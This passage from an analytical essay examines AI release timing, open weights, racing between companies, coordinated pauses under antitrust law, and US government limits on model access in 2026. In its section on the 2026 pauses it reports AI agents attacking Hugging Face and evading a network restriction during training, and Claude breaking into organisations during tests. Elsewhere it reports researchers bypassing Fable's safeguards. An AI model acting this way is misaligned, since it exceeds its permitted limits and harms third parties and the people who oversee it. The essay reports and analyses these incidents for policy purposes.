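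That range is probably too low. It assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors, but their developers could probably charge more. It also leaves out the value of adapting an open model to a new task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of open-weight models.

### Research and control

Scientists depend on downloadable weights much more than on the newest models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 522,000 papers that cited any of 1,629 AI models, and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists used had public weights. Scientists retrained or otherwise adapted the model in 40% of the cases where its weights were public and 18% of those where they were not.

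In every field examined, the models used in research papers were typically at least three years old when the papers came out. A six-month delay in releasing a new model would therefore barely affect most published research. But if developers stopped publishing weights, many scientists would have no new models to adapt, as happened for six months with AlphaFold 3.

Scientists might achieve more with larger models. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times as large collected about 1.2 times as many citations. But this is only a correlation, and well-funded laboratories can afford both larger models and better research. Cost and difficulty of use may keep scientists from using the largest models even when nobody restricts access.

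A company can also change or retire a closed model before anyone repeats an experiment that used it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible, and reviewers to reject papers that draw conclusions from a closed model without addressing the problems this causes. Public weights solve only part of the problem, since developers often withhold the training data and code, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out.

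Open weights also seem to spread control over AI more widely, though the evidence covers only part of the market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share of Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 to independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may come to dominate instead. These figures exclude closed models, which earned about 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. Signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights had reason to worry about dependence on a few suppliers, but publishing weights had not yet done much to end it.

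### Iterative deployment

OpenAI also defends early release on safety grounds. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it gradually gives the public more capable models and learns from each one before releasing the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AI to reach human-level ability in a sudden leap. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

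The argument depends on there being things a company cannot find out by itself. OpenAI told the US government that, however much it tests, it cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model. For example, OpenAI's list of GPT-2's dangers left out low-grade content made for money.

Limited access also makes rare failures harder to find. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who hold 5,000 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it even once. In a million public conversations, it would happen about ten times. And a small group of vetted users may behave too well to reveal how other people would misuse the model.

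Critics mostly object to how OpenAI applies the idea. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* points out that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February.

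*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports several other objections. Robert Trager of Oxford University said that the method works best when a developer releases models often, with small changes each time, but that OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, called the policy "reckless experimenting on the public", because people could be exposed to a harmful ability before the company had dealt with it.

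Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, supports iterative deployment and says the company was already practising it in 2019. He objected to OpenAI's suggestion that it was cautious then because it mistakenly believed AI would advance in sudden leaps. He feared that OpenAI was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold a model back.

Trager's objection is the most serious for the models of 2026. A developer can learn from a mistake only if the mistake is small enough to recover from. It can learn something useful from clumsy phishing emails with tolerable harm, but nobody should wait for a biological attack to find out whether a filter works. OpenAI accepts part of this and says it may limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

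The argument also supports wide access through an API much more strongly than it supports public weights, because a developer learns much less from a model that people run on their own machines.

### How long a delay is worth

A delay can do good at first and harm later. Suppose a developer withholds a model from the public for T months while selected defenders use it to repair software. The figures here are invented, and the units stand for whatever measure of public good the reader prefers.

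- Repairs made before attackers get the model are worth P(T) = 120(1 − e^(−T/3)). They could never be worth more than 120, and each month the defenders achieve about 28% of what remains. They do the most valuable repairs first, so later months add less.
- Keeping the model from criminals avoids misuse worth 5 a month, counting only the marginal risk.
- The public loses 25 a month, compared with using the next best model.

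The net gain from the delay is therefore:

P(T) + 5T − 25T = P(T) − 20T

| Delay | Repairs | Misuse avoided | Public benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 | 5 | 25 | +14 |
| 2 months | 58 | 10 | 50 | +18 |
| 4 months | 88 | 20 | 100 | +8 |
| 6 months | 104 | 30 | 150 | −16 |

The gain from the delay is highest after about 2.1 months, at just over 18. The delay does 20 a month of harm after subtracting the misuse it avoids. Repairs add value faster than that until the gain peaks, and more slowly afterwards. After about 4.8 months, the delay has done more harm than good.

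The best length of delay depends heavily on how good the next best model is. If the public lost only 10 a month instead of 25, the developer should wait about 6.2 months, and the net gain would be about 74. Using the value of all chatbots as the monthly loss would make almost any delay look like a disaster. Hua's results suggest that a much smaller number would be right for most programmers.

Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model at the end of the first month, without effective safeguards. Criminals can use that model, so waiting longer prevents no further misuse, and repairs no longer come before the attacks. But the public can use it too, so they stop losing 25 a month. The net gain stays at +14 however long the developer waits.

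The public may find the rival's model harder to use than criminals do, perhaps because it needs expensive hardware. If it meets only half of the public's needs, people go on losing 12.5 a month and get nothing in return. This loss cancels the +14 in about five weeks, so the developer should release its own model as soon as the rival does. If the rival's model has good safeguards, the developer can wait longer, because the public has a substitute that criminals still lack.

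### When a release cannot be undone

Averages like these can understate the case for delay when a developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can then recall them or, as Seger and colleagues add, make users install a corrected version.

Suppose that, in the same example, publishing the weights has a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of 2,000 units, which is an expected loss of 40 units. If the developer learns nothing while it waits, the expected loss is the same whether it publishes today or in six months, so it doesn't affect how long the developer should wait.

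But a developer may learn something. Suppose that a four-month study has an even chance of revealing the danger if it exists, in which case the developer cancels the release. Waiting for the study saves 20 on average, half of the 40. The four-month delay is then worth 28 instead of 8, which makes it better than the two-month delay. (This ignores the benefit that the public loses in the rare case of a cancelled release.)

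The chance to decide later with better information has a value, which economists call option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies deciding when to adopt AI, explains that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before it makes an irreversible investment with an uncertain result, because investing now gives up that chance.

According to the theory, waiting has this value only if the developer is likely to learn something that could change its decision. If it has no study planned, or would release the model whatever the study found, waiting has only drawbacks. A company that withholds a model "until we know more" should be able to say what it is trying to find out and how.

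The reply also fails as an argument against API access, at least for most dangers, because the developer can release the model, withdraw it later, and keep most of its options. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm people have already done with it. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, even a few weeks of API access might cause irreversible harm.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. A patient may die before a treatment arrives, or criminals may attack a hospital through a flaw it could have found with earlier access to a model. Anyone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm from release has to give the same weight to irreversible harm from waiting. And if a rival is about to publish equally dangerous model weights, one developer prevents very little harm by waiting.

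Sometimes a developer can learn what it needs only from real use, which is OpenAI's argument for releasing models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends small trials in such cases, because a firm can learn from a trial and still decide later whether to commit. For a developer, this could mean releasing a model to a limited group, then to everyone through an API, and only then deciding whether to release the weights. Sincere supporters of iterative deployment and people who worry about irreversible harm should both find this fairly easy to accept, though they would still disagree about how long each step should take.

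### Who bears the costs and the risks

The worked example adds up everybody's gains and losses, but different people bear them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a model of this problem. When a developer restricts access, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. They may wait for a rival's model, buy access through an intermediary or, in the attackers' case, steal one. The chance that a group has found a substitute after t years is:

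1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey starts by assuming that λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the skilled attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. An immediate release would have helped the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so on these assumptions the restriction holds back a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers.

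Unskilled criminals would have few other ways to get such a model, so the restriction stops nearly all of them, which can be enough to justify it. Commey compares controlled access, a head start for defenders, and open weights with and without safeguards, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The two rates are also assumed rather than measured. Commey's model is most useful for showing that a developer should try to estimate how long each group would take to find a substitute and how much harm or good each would do with the AI model.

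A company has its own reasons to get the decision wrong. Commey describes its aim as:

profit − χ × harm

χ (the Greek letter chi) is the share of the harm that the company itself suffers, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. If χ is 0.05, the company ignores 95% of the harm and may release a dangerous model too early.

A company deciding when to release a model ignores much of the benefit to the public, as well as much of the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the value of chatbots to American users at $172 billion a year, while consumers worldwide paid the companies only about $14 billion in 2025. A company that withholds a model loses the sales but not the much larger value that users would have got. It may therefore release the model too early or too late, depending on whether it neglects more of the harm or more of the benefit.

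A delay harms the people who would have used the model, most of all the minority for whom the next best model is a poor substitute. A release puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used AI and had no say in the decision. Victims of an attack may be able to show what happened to them, whereas a patient can rarely prove that a drug would have arrived sooner if a biologist had had a better model. Companies are therefore more likely to hear about the harm they cause by releasing a model than by withholding it. Seger and colleagues suggest enforcing safety through liability law and fines, which would make a developer bear more of the harm from a release but not from a delay.

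## Whether one company's restraint survives competition

Delaying a model's release loses most of its value once a rival releases an equally capable model without good safeguards. A developer deciding whether to wait therefore has to guess what its rivals will do, while they guess the same about it. Each may release early because it expects the others to, even if all of them would rather wait.

### Two companies and a payoff table

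Suppose two companies have built equally risky models, and adequate safeguards will take six months. The market is worth 8 units. They split it if they release together, and a company that releases alone takes all of it. Each early release also costs both companies 3 units, because an accident with either company's model would bring distrust and new rules for both.

| | B waits | B releases early |
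|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A loses 3, B gets 5 |
| A releases early | A gets 5, B loses 3 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If B releases, A loses 2 by releasing and 3 by waiting. In either case, A does better by releasing, and so does B. Both therefore release and lose 2, although each would have got 4 if both had waited.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that the companies choose once, at the same time, and can't make a binding promise. It also depends on each early release harming each company by only 3 units. If the harm were more than 4, each company would do better to wait, whatever the other did. The model counts only harm to the companies, so a release could be disastrous for the public and still be in a company's interest.

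Restraint is easier to sustain when companies face this choice repeatedly, as real ones do with every new model. Suppose each company waits until the other releases early, then releases early itself in every later round. The first company to release early gains 1 unit in that round and loses 6 in every round after it. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the company values each round at least one-seventh as much as the one before. But each company must be able to see whether the other is waiting, and must expect more rounds. A company that thinks the next model will decide the whole contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

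### How rivalry affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

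A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by an amount d. The second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − d, which is worth about s − d to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore tempting whenever es is greater than d, and the most safety the leader can afford is:

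leader's safety = d ÷ e (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be perfectly safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, and that more information can too. In a race between two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes more risks when its rival is close behind. Its safety level equals its lead, which averages only a third.

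The race model describes a contest for a single prize in which one disaster ruins everyone. Selling a chatbot is much less dramatic, but the model still explains why a company with a comfortable lead can be cautious when its followers can't, and why fear of a particular rival does so much to weaken that caution.

### LaMDA and Bard

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but did not let the public talk to it freely. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed Google to release it and left that year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had told them the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In August 2022 Google began letting people into AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few narrow LaMDA demonstrations.

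OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, so Google had to move more conservatively. This reason was commercial as well as cautious. Google also earned most of its money from advertising, much of it shown beside search results that a chatbot might replace. In the payoff table, Google had a lot to lose from releasing a chatbot early and little to gain while nobody else had released one.

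ChatGPT's success made Google less cautious. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. On 6 February, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

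That April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had objected, with one calling it "worse than useless". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready. Gennai disputed this, saying she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.

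Google held back from releasing a chatbot for about a year and a half while it had no serious competitor, then released one less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Google could fairly say it had learned from ChatGPT that millions of people were willing to use a chatbot that made mistakes, but that was information about customers' tolerance more than about safety.

### Clauses about rivals

Developers have since added provisions about competitors to their safety frameworks. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the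 other developer's.

The clause applies the idea of marginal risk, but it also ties OpenAI's standard to that of a less careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still keep its promise to be more protective. The main obstacle is that OpenAI must judge the effect on overall risk, and it makes that judgement itself.

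Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued.

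Anthropic made the same argument in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A pause by one company, it wrote, "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees that one company's pause would accomplish little. He notes that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

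The defence has some force, particularly as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, but every company can use it. As Felstead points out, each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and each one that continues gives the others a reason to do the same.

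### The pauses of 2026

Some companies did stop without waiting for the others. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around a network restriction during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

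KTVU reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. At the end of August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the payoff table, in which competition always overrides restraint. But they are also consistent with the table, because this time the companies themselves would have suffered much of the harm from carrying on. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. The pauses were also short. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI described its September pause as a real competitive cost and called for shared standards so that cautious developers would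 not be at a disadvantage.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet.

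He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models, he argued, are worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
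2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step matters for the others, because companies can't reward each other's restraint unless they can see it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would serve the public poorly, because people would wait for the benefits while companies kept racing internally. It would also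 not address Amodei's main worry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He compared developers to carmakers, who can refuse to sell a faster car until it is safe without giving up on building better ones.

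Zuckerberg was in effect saying that a company loses more than 4 units by releasing early. He may be right about a model that harms its own users. But customers have much less reason to punish a developer for harming strangers, especially if its model is the best available. OpenAI's test, for example, harmed Hugging Face, where nobody had chosen to take part in it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place. It is also best placed to be careful, so Anthropic's proposal could reflect either self-interest or caution.

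### What the companies have done since

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Publishing this was useful to the public, but it also showed competitors how fast Anthropic was moving, and in Armstrong's model that sort of information makes teams less careful. Evaluators can also provide evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises, which the model leaves out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi called the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent, but complained that both companies had withheld some of the employee-like access they promised evaluators,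 partly to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready by January. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on tightly restricted computers.

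Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If METR's estimate is right, six weeks of work in late 2026 produced about as much progress as three months had a year before. The delay was still probably short enough for Anthropic to stay near the front, so it fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, under which a company with a lead can use some of it for safety.

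Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work if it judges this safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. His other legislative proposals are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

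The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what one would expect from the payoff table. A company does as much alone as it can without losing too much ground to rivals, and asks for a rule that binds them too before it does the rest. This is reasonable, but it makes the voluntary measure a weak guide to how long a wait Anthropic thinks is needed.

The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI continued to launch their most advanced systems, and said they had planned to slow down rather than stop. On 30 November, Altman called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responded sarcastically, since Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow AI progress.

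### Whether rivals may agree to wait

The best outcome in the payoff table is for both companies to wait, but agreeing to do so could raise problems under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like one of these.

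A good motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered public safety. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages it had caused.

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and greatest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

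Legal suspicion of agreements to slow down is well founded, because they can be profitable even if there is no danger. In the earlier example, a model costs $500 million to train and $2 per unit to run, and breaks even at $7 on sales of 100 million units. If all the leading developers agree to keep their current models on the market 50% longer, this one might sell 150 million units. At the same price, its developer would make a profit of $250 million, while customers would wait longer for a better model.

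European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, Clubic reports. Roger Alford, a former American antitrust official, warned that AI companies could face a similar charge if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. But David Lawrence, another former official, thinks slowdown agreements meant to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, presumably because a catastrophe would reduce both.

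Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for protection from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

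Several current and former officials said that companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said much the same about talks OpenAI was already holding with Anthropic and Google. But talking about safety is easier to defend than agreeing to slow down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement gives companies some assurance when they share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a coordinated slowdown would need.

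Even sharing access to a model can raise antitrust concerns. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing might break the Sherman Act, because its members cooperate on security and get a model that other companies can't buy.

An agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only specific dangers, left prices and ordinary products alone, and let someone outside the companies decide when it began and ended. Even then, the companies' lawyers might advise against signing it. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely in the near term.

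## When governments decide who gets access

Felstead would rather have Congress tell developers when to stop than leave them to agree on it among themselves. In 2026 the US government began to decide who could use certain models, but it did so through objections, requests and an export rule rather than a new law. For a few months, officials made some of the choices described in earlier sections, and the companies had to respond to their restrictions.

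### An objection, then a voluntary review

In April, when about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and outsiders had already got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, was one of the users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic denied that compute was a constraint.

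Any regulator might object on the first ground, but the second is a customer's complaint. A government that uses a model and also helps decide who else may use it has a conflict of interest, much as the company selling the model does. In this case the conflict did limited damage. The objection delayed the expansion by some weeks at most, and on 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, twice as many as it had proposed.

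On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and the director of the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

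An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days for review, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Taking part might become close to compulsory in practice, according to the same note, because a developer that declined would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of American export controls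 of this kind.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite the model's safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told federal officials about the problem, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

Anthropic complied but disputed the risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Over the next two weeks, the company tried to reproduce the findings with other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the same demonstration,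 including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model that was already on sale. If this is right, the reported technique added almost no risk beyond what available models already posed.

More than 100 security experts agreed. Led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, they signed an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. The letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that the technique enabled only secure code review, according to SC Media. Stamos told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, O'Brien reports. Stamos works for an AI security company, which may have had its own reasons to want the models back, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison.

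The government said much less in public about its reasons. In general, officials argued that early access to new models would help them find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models spread, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. A stronger case can be made from Anthropic's own statements. The company had warned officials in April about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws, and Fable had the same weights as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from the public. Someone had now bypassed part of those safeguards. An official who did not yet know how much further the technique went could reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts found out.

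That argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks. It also doesn't fit the directive well, because export controls apply to foreigners and the danger was misuse by anyone. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost it. The directive also took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who had the model without cybersecurity safeguards and so had no need to bypass them.

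Gizmodo suspected that the directive had little to do with safety. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the two were in court. The dispute gave officials a possible motive to retaliate, but that doesn't show they acted on it, just as a profit motive doesn't show that a company limits access for profit. Two weeks after the directive, the administration also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon.

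On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood that his department had relied on a rule about "military intelligence end use". They asked what facts supported that finding and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

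### GPT-5.6 Sol and the return of wider access

During the same weeks, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol and had told officials that it planned a staggered launch. Lutnick then called Sam Altman and advised against even that until other agencies had approved it, according to Gizmodo, citing The Information. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office made the formal request to limit the launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened Sol to roughly 20 customers.

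Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Under the June order, developers and officials were to choose early partners together, but only if the developer volunteered. Quartz (2026) concludes that the arrangement went beyond the order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding access company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

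A source told Axios that the government asked for the limit because Sol had "Mythos-like" abilities, and OpenAI's own figures partly support that comparison. On the ExploitBench test, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself.

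Access widened again within weeks:

| 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | It lifted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide |
| July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a government evaluation |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

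Fable came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also says that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, but if it is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified taking the model offline for so long. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

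### Whether the companies were consistent

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release.

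This fits OpenAI's earlier reasons fairly well. The company has long argued for wide access in gradual steps, and it had planned a phased release of Sol anyway because it was unsure how people might combine the model with other tools. But every drawback it saw in the government's list also applies to OpenAI's own lists. It picked the first customers for GPT-3, and it later kept GPT-6 Cyber for security teams it had vetted. Altman was objecting to who did the choosing. He may have thought OpenAI would choose better, and a company also has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers.

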